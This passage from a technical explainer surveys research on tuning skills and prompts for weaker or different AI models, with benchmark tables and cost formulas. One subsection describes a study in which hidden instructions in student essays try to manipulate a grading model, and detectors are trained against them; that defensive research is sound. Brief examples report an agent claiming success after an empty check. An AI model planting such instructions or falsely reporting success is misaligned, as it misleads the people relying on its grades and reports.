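Each comparison needs several runs, because answers also change by chance. The developer should also check that the follower read the guidance. An agent often sees only a skill's name, a one-line description and a file path, and has to open the file to read the rest. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that agents were more likely to use a skill when its full text was in the prompt, but those that used it followed it about equally well either way. *The Regression Tax* (2026) adds that the description stays in the prompt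 at every step and can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent never opens the file. A fair run without the skill therefore has to leave out the description too.

### Steps that only the strong model takes

In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills that leave steps out. They hypothesised that a strong model silently adds the missing steps, while a weaker one omits them. They took public skills that already worked for a strong model and gave them unchanged to weaker models from the same family.

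The skills were tested on three benchmarks. SpreadsheetBench has 200 tasks based on requests in online forums, such as inserting a formula or filtering rows. OfficeQA has 70 questions that require finding a table in old US Treasury bulletins and calculating a figure from it. DABench has 150 questions about data files, which the agent answers by writing code. The skills raised the scores of the strong models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-122B, by 1.3 to 8.5 points.

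The table shows the share of cases the weaker models solved. EvoSkill is an existing method that revises a skill using only the weaker model's own failures. The last column gives results after Lan and colleagues' repair.

| Follower | Test | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Skill Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | SpreadsheetBench | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | OfficeQA | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
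| GPT-4.1 Mini | DABench | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | SpreadsheetBench | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OfficeQA | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | DABench | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | SpreadsheetBench | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | DABench | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

In six of the eight rows, the weaker model did worse with the original skill than with no skill. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, fell from 48.0% to 39.5% on SpreadsheetBench, a loss of 17 tasks. The falls on OfficeQA could be chance, since they amount to only five or six questions. Chance is a much less likely explanation for Qwen3.5-2B's fall from 29 right answers to 11.

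### Finding and repairing the gaps

The repair starts by comparing how a strong and a weak agent did the same task. Raw records are hard to compare because models use different commands and wording, so another model turns each run into a list of steps. It gives every step one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short tag describing what the agent did. It labels both runs together so that the same technique gets the same tag.

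A program then calculates the edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of lining up the two lists without changing their order. A pair of steps costs 0 if role and tag both match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the tag matches and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner costs 1. For a strong run of m steps and a weak run of n steps, the distance is

$$\frac{1}{m+n}\,\min_{A}\Big[\sum_{(i,j)\in A}\delta(v_i,v'_j)+(m-|A|)+(n-|A|)\Big]$$

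where A is a way of pairing steps, |A| is the number of pairs and δ is the cost of a pair. Dividing by m + n, the cost of pairing nothing, puts the result between 0 and 1. In Lan and colleagues' own small example, each run has five steps and the cheapest alignment costs 4.0, so the distance is 4.0/(5 + 5), or 0.40.

The next table shows where such costs come from. The weak run is a real run by GPT-4.1 Mini, which had to rebuild a spreadsheet with fixed totals. The strong run is invented.

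| Strong run | Weak run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: load the skill | Setup: load the skill | 0 |
| Setup: read the task | Setup: read the task | 0 |
| Setup: inspect the original formatting | – | 1 |
| Execute: rebuild the sheet | Execute: rebuild the sheet | 0 |
| Validate: read back the edited cells | Validate: recalculate the workbook | 0.5 |
| Output: save the file | Output: save the file | 0 |

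The two differences add up to 1.5 out of a possible 11, which gives a distance of 0.14. The smaller one may matter more. GPT-4.1 Mini checked its work by recalculating the file's formulas, which produced no errors because the file contained no formulas. Reading back the cells would have tested the file's totals.

A model called the diagnoser looks for specific gaps, because the distance doesn't show what to change. The weak agent may have missed a step, done one to a lower standard, added one that failed, worked in the wrong order or not loaded a skill it needed. The diagnoser groups gaps that recur across up to 20 training tasks and proposes an edit for each group. A missing step usually becomes a required one, while a harmful extra step becomes a prohibition. One failed task is enough to justify an edit, so grouping gives only limited protection against rules that fit a single case.

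Another model then edits the skill, and the weak agent tries the training tasks again. If an edit fails to close a gap, the diagnoser has to try a different kind of instruction instead of rewording the old one. For example, an early edit made GPT-4.1 Mini recalculate spreadsheets more often, but the model still finished without checking the right cells. In one task it read back row 4 when the answers belonged in row 3, and in another it ran a check that printed nothing and then reported success. The next edit required it to reopen the file and check the cells named in the task, several edited rows, and one row that should not have changed.

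The cycle repeats up to six times. The program then picks the version with the best score on 30 validation cases, so each case counts for 3.3 points.

### What the repair gained

GPT-4.1 Mini improved most on spreadsheets, from 15.5% without a skill to 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with the repaired skill. It reached 36.5% with EvoSkill, so the strong model's runs seem to have contained useful information that the weak model's failures did not. The repaired skill also beat EvoSkill by about nine points for both Qwen models. In the other five comparisons, it won four by less than five points and tied one.

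Several of the gains over having no skill are small. GPT-4.1 Mini gained 1.5 points on OfficeQA, which is one question out of 70, and the two Qwen models solved eight and four more cases. For these models, the repair mostly removed the harm the original skill had done.

The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped the strong model. GPT-5.4 scored 67.5% with the original skill, 76.5% with the version repaired for GPT-4.1 Mini and 81.3% with the version repaired for GPT-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 had been taking the implicit steps inconsistently. Because GPT-5.4 also improved, the weaker models caught up less than it first appears. Lan and colleagues calculate that GPT-4.1 Mini closed 55% of the gap on SpreadsheetBench, but they measured the gap to GPT-5.4 with the original skill. When both models used the skill repaired for GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5.4 was still 28 points ahead.

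Missing steps may not have caused most of the harm. On SpreadsheetBench, the original skill made GPT-5.4-mini's steps more like those in the strong GPT-5.4 runs, reducing the distance from 0.227 to 0.111, but its accuracy fell by 8.5 points. Part of this drop in distance is probably automatic, because a run without a skill has no skill-loading step. The repair then raised accuracy by 12 points but reduced the distance only to 0.095.

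The edits suggest another cause. The original skill required the agent to always write Excel formulas instead of fixed values, but the version repaired for GPT-5.4-mini allows fixed values when the task asks for them. A weak agent could have got such tasks wrong by following the original rule literally, while a strong one would have made an exception. Lan and colleagues didn't test this kind of edit separately from the added steps.

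The repaired skill also contains some very specific advice that looks like overfitting, such as how to total category codes like "A2" and "F3". Even so, the repaired skills helped on a different test of 250 questions about tables. GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2% with the repaired one, while GPT-5.4-mini gained only two points, or five questions. Lan and colleagues give no score without a skill on this test, so some of the gain may again come from removing harm caused by the original skill.

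The method needs a strong agent that can already solve some of the tasks, since its runs serve as the examples to copy. It can also make a skill much longer. In the version for GPT-5.4-mini, the instruction for editing a workbook grew from one short line to several hundred words, which gives a weak model more to keep track of.

### Too many instructions

Errors compound across instructions as they do across the steps of a long calculation. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested models with up to ten instructions at once. As the number of instructions grew, models still followed most of them, but the share of answers that satisfied all of them kept falling.

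In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as a word-count range, an exact closing sentence and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows how often each model followed all the rules.

| Follower | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
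| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 kept all 40 rules twice as often as the cheaper Haiku 4.5. If a model were equally likely to keep each rule and its errors were independent, Sonnet 5 would be keeping each rule about 96.5% of the time and Haiku 4.5 about 94.8%, so a small difference in reliability on each rule can greatly change how often a model keeps them all. With ten rules, the same calculation gives 99.4% and 98.4%. Adding rules therefore seems to make each one harder to keep, as well as giving the model more chances to fail.

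Eliav found no format for the rules that was reliably best. Moving them from the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, to the user's message raised Haiku 4.5's score by 6.6 points at 160 rules but lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7.

A model's size alone doesn't reliably predict how many rules it can follow. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on up to 12 rules at a time. Llama 3.1 405B followed every rule in 12.4% of its answers, against 11.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, which has about a sixth as many weights. The best model, GPT-5.5, followed every rule at least half the time with up to six rules. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate dropped below half with three rules or fewer.

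Those limits are lower than Eliav's because Vasileva's rules were harder, such as avoiding a letter throughout or making a sentence correctly state its own length. With each added rule, compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, fell about twice as much as compliance with rules about particular words. Having a model plan its answer first made no difference. Letting it correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

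Tests with easier instructions show much higher limits, which have also risen quickly. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best model included 68% of the 500. The software company Arize repeated the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that frontier models included all 500. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss some at about 750. However, Arize tested no small current models, and including a given word is a very simple instruction.

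A cheap model's limit also depends on how many rules apply at once. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. A written policy is usually easier to follow, because a document with 60 rules may have only three that apply to a particular message. Eliav's and Vasileva's tests, in which every rule applies to every answer, therefore probably overstate the problem for policies. The model still has to find those three rules, and long documents cause other problems. *AGENTIF* (2025), which tested models on instructions from real agent applications, found that they almost never followed every instruction when the text exceeded 6,000 words.

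A developer who suspects overload should use a program to count broken rules where possible. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten instructions in which the success rate was 65.7% when a judge model checked the requirements and 21.3% when a program did.

### Rules that replace better judgment

SF Express's unrefined audit rules made Claude Opus less accurate than it was without any rules. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, found a similar effect with much smaller models in ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks. They gave four Qwen3 models the same principles, written at three levels of detail. The 8B model did best without the principles, the 4B model with the medium version, and the 14B and 32B models with the most detailed version.

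Without skills, Qwen3-8B often solved tasks with a short series of direct actions. The skills led it to explore and deliberate more than it needed to. With the medium version of the skills, its success at the easier task of finding one object and putting it somewhere fell from 19 out of 35 to 6, while its success at the harder task of heating an object rose from 1 out of 16 to 5.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, MASA, adapts the skills to each follower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads a profile of the follower and the records of its failures, then rewrites the skills. The program tests each rewrite and builds on the ones that work best. Its score also penalises actions that change nothing, a sign that the follower has stalled. The table gives success rates on 140 household tasks.

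| Follower | No skills | Shared skills | One rewrite from the profile | MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% |

A single rewrite based on the profile still left the 8B model below its score without skills, so most of the benefit came from trying out different versions. Trying them out takes hundreds or thousands of runs for each follower, so Yu and colleagues trained a 4B model to imitate the successful rewrites in one pass. When it was trained only on examples from other environments, its rewrites beat DeepSeek's single rewrite by 1.5 to 3.0 points on three kinds of household task. That is only one or two tasks out of 68. Adding examples from other household tasks increased the lead to between 7.4 and 13.2 points for the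 three larger followers.

A skill can also lead an agent to skip useful work by making the task seem finished. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a case in which a skill's last step was to commit and document the work. The agent stopped after that step and skipped the validation it needed to pass the tests, which it had done when working without the skill.

Adding checks everywhere is risky, because a model that follows guidance carefully may already check its work enough. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) classified 182 cases in which a skill made an agent less efficient. In 36.8% of them, the skill had led to excessive testing, debugging or rebuilding. The step of reading spreadsheets back, which helps one model, could likewise be unnecessary work for a model that already checks enough.

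Li and colleagues examined the SkillsBench tasks on which skills lowered the pass rate. In some, agents followed a general recipe instead of a better direct approach, and in others they used a tool the skill recommended but couldn't debug it. The losses were 1.9 to 7.4 points, or only one to four attempts out of 54, so chance may explain many of them. Their advice is still sensible: a skill should state when it does not apply and which steps are optional.

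### Tasks beyond the follower's ability

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, conclude that skills are especially useful when a model can carry out the procedure but still has room to improve. Their system compares each failed run with the most similar successful run by the same agent, so some of the advice describes things the agent has already done. The system then runs the agent on the same cases with and without the skill, and counts the errors the skill fixed minus the right answers it broke. If this net gain is too small, the system withdraws the skill.

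Ma and colleagues tested eight models on ten sets of tasks. Accuracy improved in 50 of the 80 combinations, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. Accuracy fell in so few partly because of the design, since a model works as it did before when the program withdraws its skill.

One of the ten sets, a group of social-reasoning puzzles, illustrates their conclusion. Gemma 4 26B already solved 98% of the puzzles, so it had almost no room to improve. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 58% to 80% and GPT-5.4-mini from 56% to 80%. Qwen 2.5 7B started at 54%, almost level with GPT-5.4-mini, but did not improve.

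Qwen may have lacked the ability to carry out the procedure, or its skill may have been worse, since each model had a skill based on its own runs. The skill's failure to help is consistent with both explanations, so separating them would take a direct test of whether Qwen can perform the individual steps.

In additional chemistry tests, skills raised accuracy at predicting reaction yields by an average of 16.1 points across six models, but they helped only a few models predict molecular properties. According to Ma and colleagues, this is because predicting properties depends more on recalling chemical facts than on following a procedure.

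GPT-4.1 Mini's results on OfficeQA also look like a failure of ability. The repaired skill brought its steps much closer to GPT-5.4's, reducing the distance from 0.335 without a skill to 0.177. But GPT-4.1 Mini answered only one more question correctly, and its score of 18.6% was still far below the 57.1% GPT-5.4 scored with the original skill. Lan and colleagues expect explicit steps to fix many failures of procedure but few failures of ability.

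A model's bad habit can look like a lack of ability. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-14B succeeded at 2.8% of tasks without skills, while the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded at 23.0%. Yu and colleagues found that the larger model wrote long passages of reasoning before each action and ran out of steps. The shared skills lowered its success rate to 1.6%, but the skills MASA fitted to it raised the rate to 29.2%.

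## Using guidance on a model it was not tuned for

A company that tuned its message rules on one model may have to run them on a successor when the provider retires the original. Another company may want to use a model that is too expensive to run a whole search on, and may tune on a cheaper model instead. In both cases, a model has to apply text that was shaped by a different model's errors.

Even well-written rules may suit a model badly if they are based on a different model's errors. For example, Claude Sonnet could write rules based on GPT-4.1 Nano's errors, and Claude Haiku could then use them. The rules may suit Haiku badly if it makes different errors from Nano.

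### How to read a transfer table

Researchers usually measure transfer by tuning a prompt on each of several models, then running every prompt on every model. The table gives invented results for three models. Each entry is the change in points from that model's score with the seed prompt.

| Prompt tuned on | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +12 | +5 | −3 |
| Model B | +6 | +7 | +1 |
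| Model C | +4 | +9 | +8 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how each model's score changed with the prompt tuned for it. The fairest comparisons are within a column, because the model following the prompt and the test cases stay the same. In the last column, model C loses three points with A's prompt and gains eight with its own. In the middle column, model B does better with C's prompt than with its own. This can happen if the search for B's prompt was unlucky, or if C's errors were more useful to the prompt writer than B's.

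Let S_j(p) be model j's score with prompt p, p₀ the seed prompt and p_i the prompt tuned on model i. The gain from borrowing a prompt and the loss from not tuning a new one are then

$$G_{ij}=S_j(p_i)-S_j(p_0), \qquad L_{ij}=S_j(p_j)-S_j(p_i)$$

A borrowed prompt can be much better than the seed and still much worse than one tuned on the new model.

Raw scores can be misleading, because a better model usually scores higher with any prompt. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt on GPT-4.1 Nano, where it scored 40.6% on IFBench, the instruction-following test. The same prompt scored 67.9% on the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna. But the untuned seed prompt's score rose almost as much, from 37.4% to 64.3%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change of model.

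### Mixed results on chess and textual inference

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each model was given the position and a list of legal moves, and solved a puzzle only if it found every move in the solution. Six optimisers tuned prompts on 559 puzzles, and another 559 were used for testing. The paper's transfer table, which shows how prompts tuned for one model perform on others, includes tuned prompts from seven of the models. It has none from the eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, because that model's best prompt was still the seed prompt.

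Of the 49 entries off the diagonal, 31 were positive, 16 were negative and two were zero. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, helped all seven other models. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best optimiser running on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%.

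Many of these changes are small. Jev's prompt raised one model's score by 0.18 points, or one puzzle in 559. Lesort and colleagues also picked the seven prompts by their scores on the test puzzles. This inflates the diagonal, and may slightly inflate the other entries because they use the same puzzles.

Results were worse on a language task. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA separately on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The models had to decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. Using a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, or between five and six of the 400 test questions. Moving a prompt from model A to model B also gave a different result from moving one from B to A.

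With a borrowed prompt, a model gave the same answer as with its original prompt on 90.4% of the questions, on average. Chlenski and colleagues also gave ten prompts from a search on GPT-4.1 to all the models and measured how far each prompt moved a model's confidence on each question. The shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another's. The same prompt evidently affected different questions in different models, which makes it hard to predict its effect on a new model from its effect on the old one.

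The chess results may look better partly because the two studies were designed differently. Each chess prompt was the best from several optimisers and runs, while each model in the language study had a single GEPA search of 20 steps. Such a short search may not have found much worth using on another model.

### Detecting hidden instructions

Prompt injection means planting text in a document to manipulate a model that reads it. In *AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the documents are student essays, some with hidden instructions meant to get a higher mark from a grading model. One part of the system writes attacks and another writes instructions for detecting them, each responding to the other's latest version. The main experiment used GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows the share of 143 real student attacks that each model detected.

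| Model | Seed | Mini's text, 4 rounds | Mini's text, 8 rounds | Own text, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 8% | 78% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1% | 7% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 21% | 39% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 91% | 98% | – |

Every model did better with the borrowed text than with the seed, so a transfer table that used the seed as its baseline would show only gains. The loss appears when the borrowed text is compared with text tuned on the model itself. After four rounds, Flash-Lite detected 21% of attacks with the text tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini and 89% with the text tuned on Flash-Lite. It could recognise the attacks, but the borrowed text made it too reluctant to flag them. However, it wrongly flagged 19 of 100 honest essays with its own text and none with the borrowed text.

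Nano's result is less clear. Tuning the instructions on Nano itself raised detection to only 34%, so limited ability probably explains much of its low score with instructions tuned for another model. But each model also seems to have written the instructions and attacks for its own tuning run, so the quality of Nano's writing may have limited the 34% result.

### From small models to larger ones

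The best results tend to come from moving a prompt to a stronger model, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA on Qwen3 8B and gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4.1 Mini, where they worked better than prompts that rival optimisers had tuned directly on that model. Oved and colleagues cite a similar move by Gao and colleagues, from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to one with 30 billion.

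It makes sense that guidance tuned for a weak model would help a strong one if the weak model needs every step spelled out and the strong one can easily follow the same steps. Moving guidance from a strong model to a weak one is riskier, as Lan and colleagues found with public skills. But the pattern isn't reliable. Lesort and colleagues found it in only a few of their chess pairs, and in the *WikiSkill* experiments a small model's spreadsheet skills made Gemini 3.5 Flash perform worse.

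### Procedures and workarounds

Those spreadsheet skills contained workarounds for the small model's difficulties, which suggests that whether guidance works on another model depends on its content as well as the direction of the move. General procedures might work on most models, while corrections of one model's habits might not. In the shop example, "Check whether the order has left" should help any model that skips the check. "Answer at once, without explaining" might help a model that runs out of space but harm one that needs to reason first.

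Conventions should also carry over. The rule that messages about a recalled kettle are urgent describes how the shop works, so it stays true whichever model reads it.

The most direct evidence comes from Takada, Okatsu and colleagues (2026), in *APO-DD*. Their task is to separate the conversations in a group chat where several people talk at once. The prompt has two parts, the instructions and the layout of the chat messages, and an adapted version of GEPA can tune either part alone. They tuned prompts on Qwen3.5-9B for four versions of the task, then used the tuned prompts unchanged on Gemma 4 12B.

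On Qwen, a tuned layout improved the score in all four versions, while tuned instructions did not consistently help. On Gemma, the tuned instructions beat the seed in three versions and were identical to it in the fourth, where the search had found nothing better. The tuned layouts transferred worse, scoring below the seed in most versions, even though they had helped Qwen more reliably.

The chess results fit this loosely. Flash Lite gained most from optimisers that add worked examples to the prompt, and its best prompts were on average 78% examples by length. Jev picks its answer from the list of legal moves, so it can't make an illegal move or format an answer wrongly. This left the writer with only mistakes about chess to correct, which may be why Jev's prompt was useful to so many other models, though Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

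The evidence is still limited. Takada and colleagues ran one search per setting and tested one new model, and at least one of their layouts also contained brief instructions. The language study by Chlenski and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because judging whether a passage supports a statement should mostly call for general advice, yet the borrowed prompts didn't help on average.

Knowing that an instruction transferred also makes it easy to call it a general procedure. A better test would be to sort the lines of a tuned prompt into procedures, conventions and workarounds before seeing which ones transfer, then delete one group at a time and run each version on several models. If the explanation is right, deleting the workarounds should lower the score on the original model and raise it on the others. A compression step like GRACE's, which replaces specific instructions with general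 ones, might then help prompts transfer.

### Translating prompts between models

A developer who has to replace a model could rerun the whole search on the new one. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to avoid doing this for every task. It uses a reflective loop to tune prompts for a small set of calibration tasks on both the old model and the new one. It then learns from these pairs how prompts for the two models differ. For another task, it uses what it learned to adapt the old prompt to the new model, without a further search or any change to either model's weights.

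The method depends on the two models differing in similar ways from task to task. If the new model always needs a stricter description of the output format, a few pairs should reveal it. But pairs from unrelated tasks won't help if the new model needs more detail on refunds and less on deliveries. The calibration searches also cost money, so the method suits a company with dozens of prompts to move better than a shop with one. The shop could instead continue its search on the new model, starting from the old prompt.

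### Tuning on a cheap model for an expensive one

Oved and colleagues avoid searching with an expensive follower. They run GEPA with a cheap follower and a strong writer, then give the finished prompt unchanged to a more expensive follower. The follower accounts for over 96% of the tokens in a search because it has to answer the validation questions for every promising candidate prompt. Using a cheap follower therefore removes most of the cost, even when the writer is expensive.

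The next table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's scores, averaged over three runs, with guidance from two searches. In one search, Luna was both follower and writer. In the other, GPT-4.1 Nano was the follower and GPT-5.5 was the writer.

| Task | Seed prompt | Tuned on Luna | Tuned on Nano | Cost of search on Luna | Cost of search on Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.6 | 50.4 | 59.4 | $102.0 | $7.3 |
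| IFBench | 64.3 | 66.6 | 67.9 | $32.6 | $3.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 72.1 | 76.4 | 75.2 | $16.3 | $2.9 |
| HoVer | 51.7 | 64.8 | 63.6 | $94.2 | $8.5 |

The prompt from the cheap search did at least as well in 36 of 48 comparisons of this kind, which covered models from several companies. The worst shortfall was 6.1% of the score that tuning on the target model achieved. The cheap searches cost 5.6 to 14 times less in the GPT and Claude groups and 25 to 54 times less with Gemini, whose expensive models write long reasoning on every validation question.

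The average advantage of the cheap search was 2.8%, but this is not a good reason to expect borrowed prompts to be better. The 48 comparisons reuse the same few expensive searches, two of which went badly. Luna's own search on HotpotQA lost to every borrowed prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5's own search on IFBench lost to every borrowed prompt from a strong writer. The six comparisons with those two searches account for more than half of the average advantage. When Oved and colleagues gave less weight to the noisier results, the average fell slightly below zero. The cheap search is still useful because it achieves roughly equal scores at a much lower cost.

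A cheaper model also isn't always weaker. Half of the comparisons used Qwen3 8B as the cheap follower, because its open weights let the researchers run it themselves. On LiveBench-Math, it scored 67.5% to 70.2% with its tuned prompts, while GPT-4.1 Mini, a paid model, scored about 60% with the same prompts. Some prompts moved to a more expensive model were therefore moved to a less able one, and they remained effective there too.

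### How much the writer contributes to transfer

The two searches on Luna and Nano differed in both the follower and the writer. To separate their effects, Oved and colleagues tried all four combinations of two followers and two writers on IFBench and tested the prompts on Haiku 4.5.

| Follower during the search | Writer | Score on Nano | Score on Haiku 4.5 | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Haiku 4.5 | 41.2 | 39.5 | $1.95 |
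| GPT-4.1 Nano | Sonnet 5 | 40.2 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | – | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 | – | 56.0 | $28.52 |

When Sonnet wrote the prompts, tuning them on Haiku instead of Nano raised Haiku's score by only 1.4 points. When Haiku wrote them, the gain was 7.6 points. A strong writer therefore seems to reduce the loss from tuning on the wrong model. The two writers' Nano-tuned prompts scored about the same on Nano but differed by 15 points on Haiku. On HotpotQA, the gap between the same two writers' prompts was 1.2 points on Nano and 8.9 on Haiku.

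IFBench on Haiku is an unusual case, however. The seed prompt scored 21.3% on Haiku and 37.4% on the weaker Nano, so something in it probably worked badly on Haiku. Sonnet may have been better at removing that fault, and the advantage of a strong writer could be smaller if the seed prompt were better.

Oved and colleagues suggest that cheap followers lead the writer to be more explicit. Prompts from the cheap searches were longer in 40 of 52 pairs and had a higher share of words like "must" and "never" in 35. But the writers also differed in those pairs, and strong writers may just write that way. Length alone is also a poor guide, since Fu and colleagues found that shorter prompts worked better on unfamiliar followers.

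Prompts that score equally on the cheap model can score very differently on the target model, so a developer has to test them on the target to choose between them. This means running each prompt once over some labelled cases, which is much cheaper than a full search. The test should include the seed prompt, which can outscore tuned ones. On IFBench with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the seed prompt scored 73.1%, compared with 71.2% for the prompt tuned on that model and 69.7% for the one tuned on a different model.

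## What the split between writer and follower costs and saves

A developer who uses a strong model to write guidance for a cheaper one pays for the optimisation upfront, then saves a little on each case. Whether the savings cover that cost depends on the number of cases, the length of the guidance and the cost of a mistake.

### The break-even volume

The cost of optimisation, C, covers labels, calls to the writer and rollouts of the follower. Open-ended answers may also need a judge model, which adds a call to each rollout. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that proposes a code check where the possible answers are limited and a judge model only where they are not. Running the search with a cheap follower, as Oved and colleagues did, also reduces C.

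After that, each case costs F with the strong model or f with the guided cheap one. The second figure includes the guidance itself, because the follower has to read it again on every call. The break-even volume is the number of cases after which the saving per case has repaid C:

$$N = \frac{C}{F - f}$$

If optimisation costs $50, the strong model costs 2 cents per case and the guided cheap model costs 0.2 cents, the break-even number of cases, N, is about 2,800. A shop that handles 1,000 messages a month would recover the $50 in just under three months. If it had to tune again every two months, because its provider kept replacing the model or its customers kept asking about new things, it would never break even.

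Labels can cost far more than the model calls. If the shop pays staff $1 a message to label 300 messages, C rises to $350 and N to about 19,400. A run of SF Express's automated refinement cost only $5 to $10 because the company already had the labels. A developer who stays with the strong model also needs labelled cases to test it, so C should include only the extra labels that the split requires.

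### The cost of extra errors

Suppose the guided cheap model gets a share d more of the cases wrong than the strong model does, and each error costs L on average in refunds, staff time or lost custom. The break-even volume becomes

$$N = \frac{C}{F - f - dL}$$

The table continues the example, with C still at $50.

| Errors compared with the strong model | Cost of an error | Net saving per case | Break-even volume |
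|---|---|---|---|
| The same | Any | 1.8 cents | 2,800 |
| 1 more in 100 | $1 | 0.8 cents | 6,250 |
| 1 more in 100 | $2 | −0.2 cents | Never |
| 1 fewer in 100 | $1 | 2.8 cents | 1,800 |

If the split causes one extra error in 100 cases, it loses money once an error costs more than $1.80. That is a low threshold for many business decisions, since a few minutes of somebody's time costs more.

Measuring d precisely enough is also hard. Suppose the shop tests both models on 300 messages, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them. The 95% confidence interval for d is then about 3.6 points either way. At $1 an error, that is 3.6 cents per case either way, twice what the cheaper model saves. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 3,800 labelled messages, which could cost much more than the optimisation.

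The choice of test cases can also bias d. Martin warns against picking cases on the basis that today's model fails them, because the test then measures that model's particular weaknesses. If the shop tested both models on messages the cheap one had got wrong, the strong one would look much better by comparison than it would on an ordinary day's messages.

### What searches have cost

Zhao and colleagues logged the cost of their searches, which used GPT-5.4-mini as the follower. The table gives the average gain on new cases, in points, and the cost of the follower's calls for one run. PRISM, their own method, edits code as well as prompts.

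| Method | Gain on BFCL | Cost | Gain on τ²-Retail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +2.0 | $15 | −4.7 | $2 |
| MIPROv2 | +5.8 | $49 | +6.1 | $22 |
| PRISM | +14.2 | $103 | +14.9 | $13 |

GEPA runs on τ²-Retail cost $2 each, but only a quarter of them improved the score, so the price of one run understates the cost of a successful one. If a share r of runs produces useful guidance, a developer has to pay for 1/r runs on average to get one success. At GEPA's rate, that means four runs, or $8, plus the cost of testing on enough fresh cases to identify the successful run.

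The choice of follower can change the cost more than the result. On BFCL, a PRISM run cost $582 with GPT-5.4 as the follower and $126 with GPT-5.4-mini, including the writer's calls, but the average gains were almost identical at 12.0 and 12.1 points. Claude Opus 4.7 was clearly the best writer on BFCL, but it cost $142 a run, against $12 for GPT-OSS-120B. On τ²-Retail, Kimi K2.5 did about as well as Opus and cost $2 a run, so it makes sense to try a cheap writer first.

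Long searches can waste a lot of money. *Can Claude Code in a loop improve a production enterprise AI agent*, by jeremytian, describes a team that tested three automatic optimisers on a company's working agent. The tests cost about $67,000, including the agent's runs and the judge's calls. Precision rose from 0.734 to between 0.818 and 0.877, but every optimiser found its best solution very early. Stopping after several rounds without a better validation score would have kept most of the gain at a fraction of the cost.

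### Current prices and prompt caching

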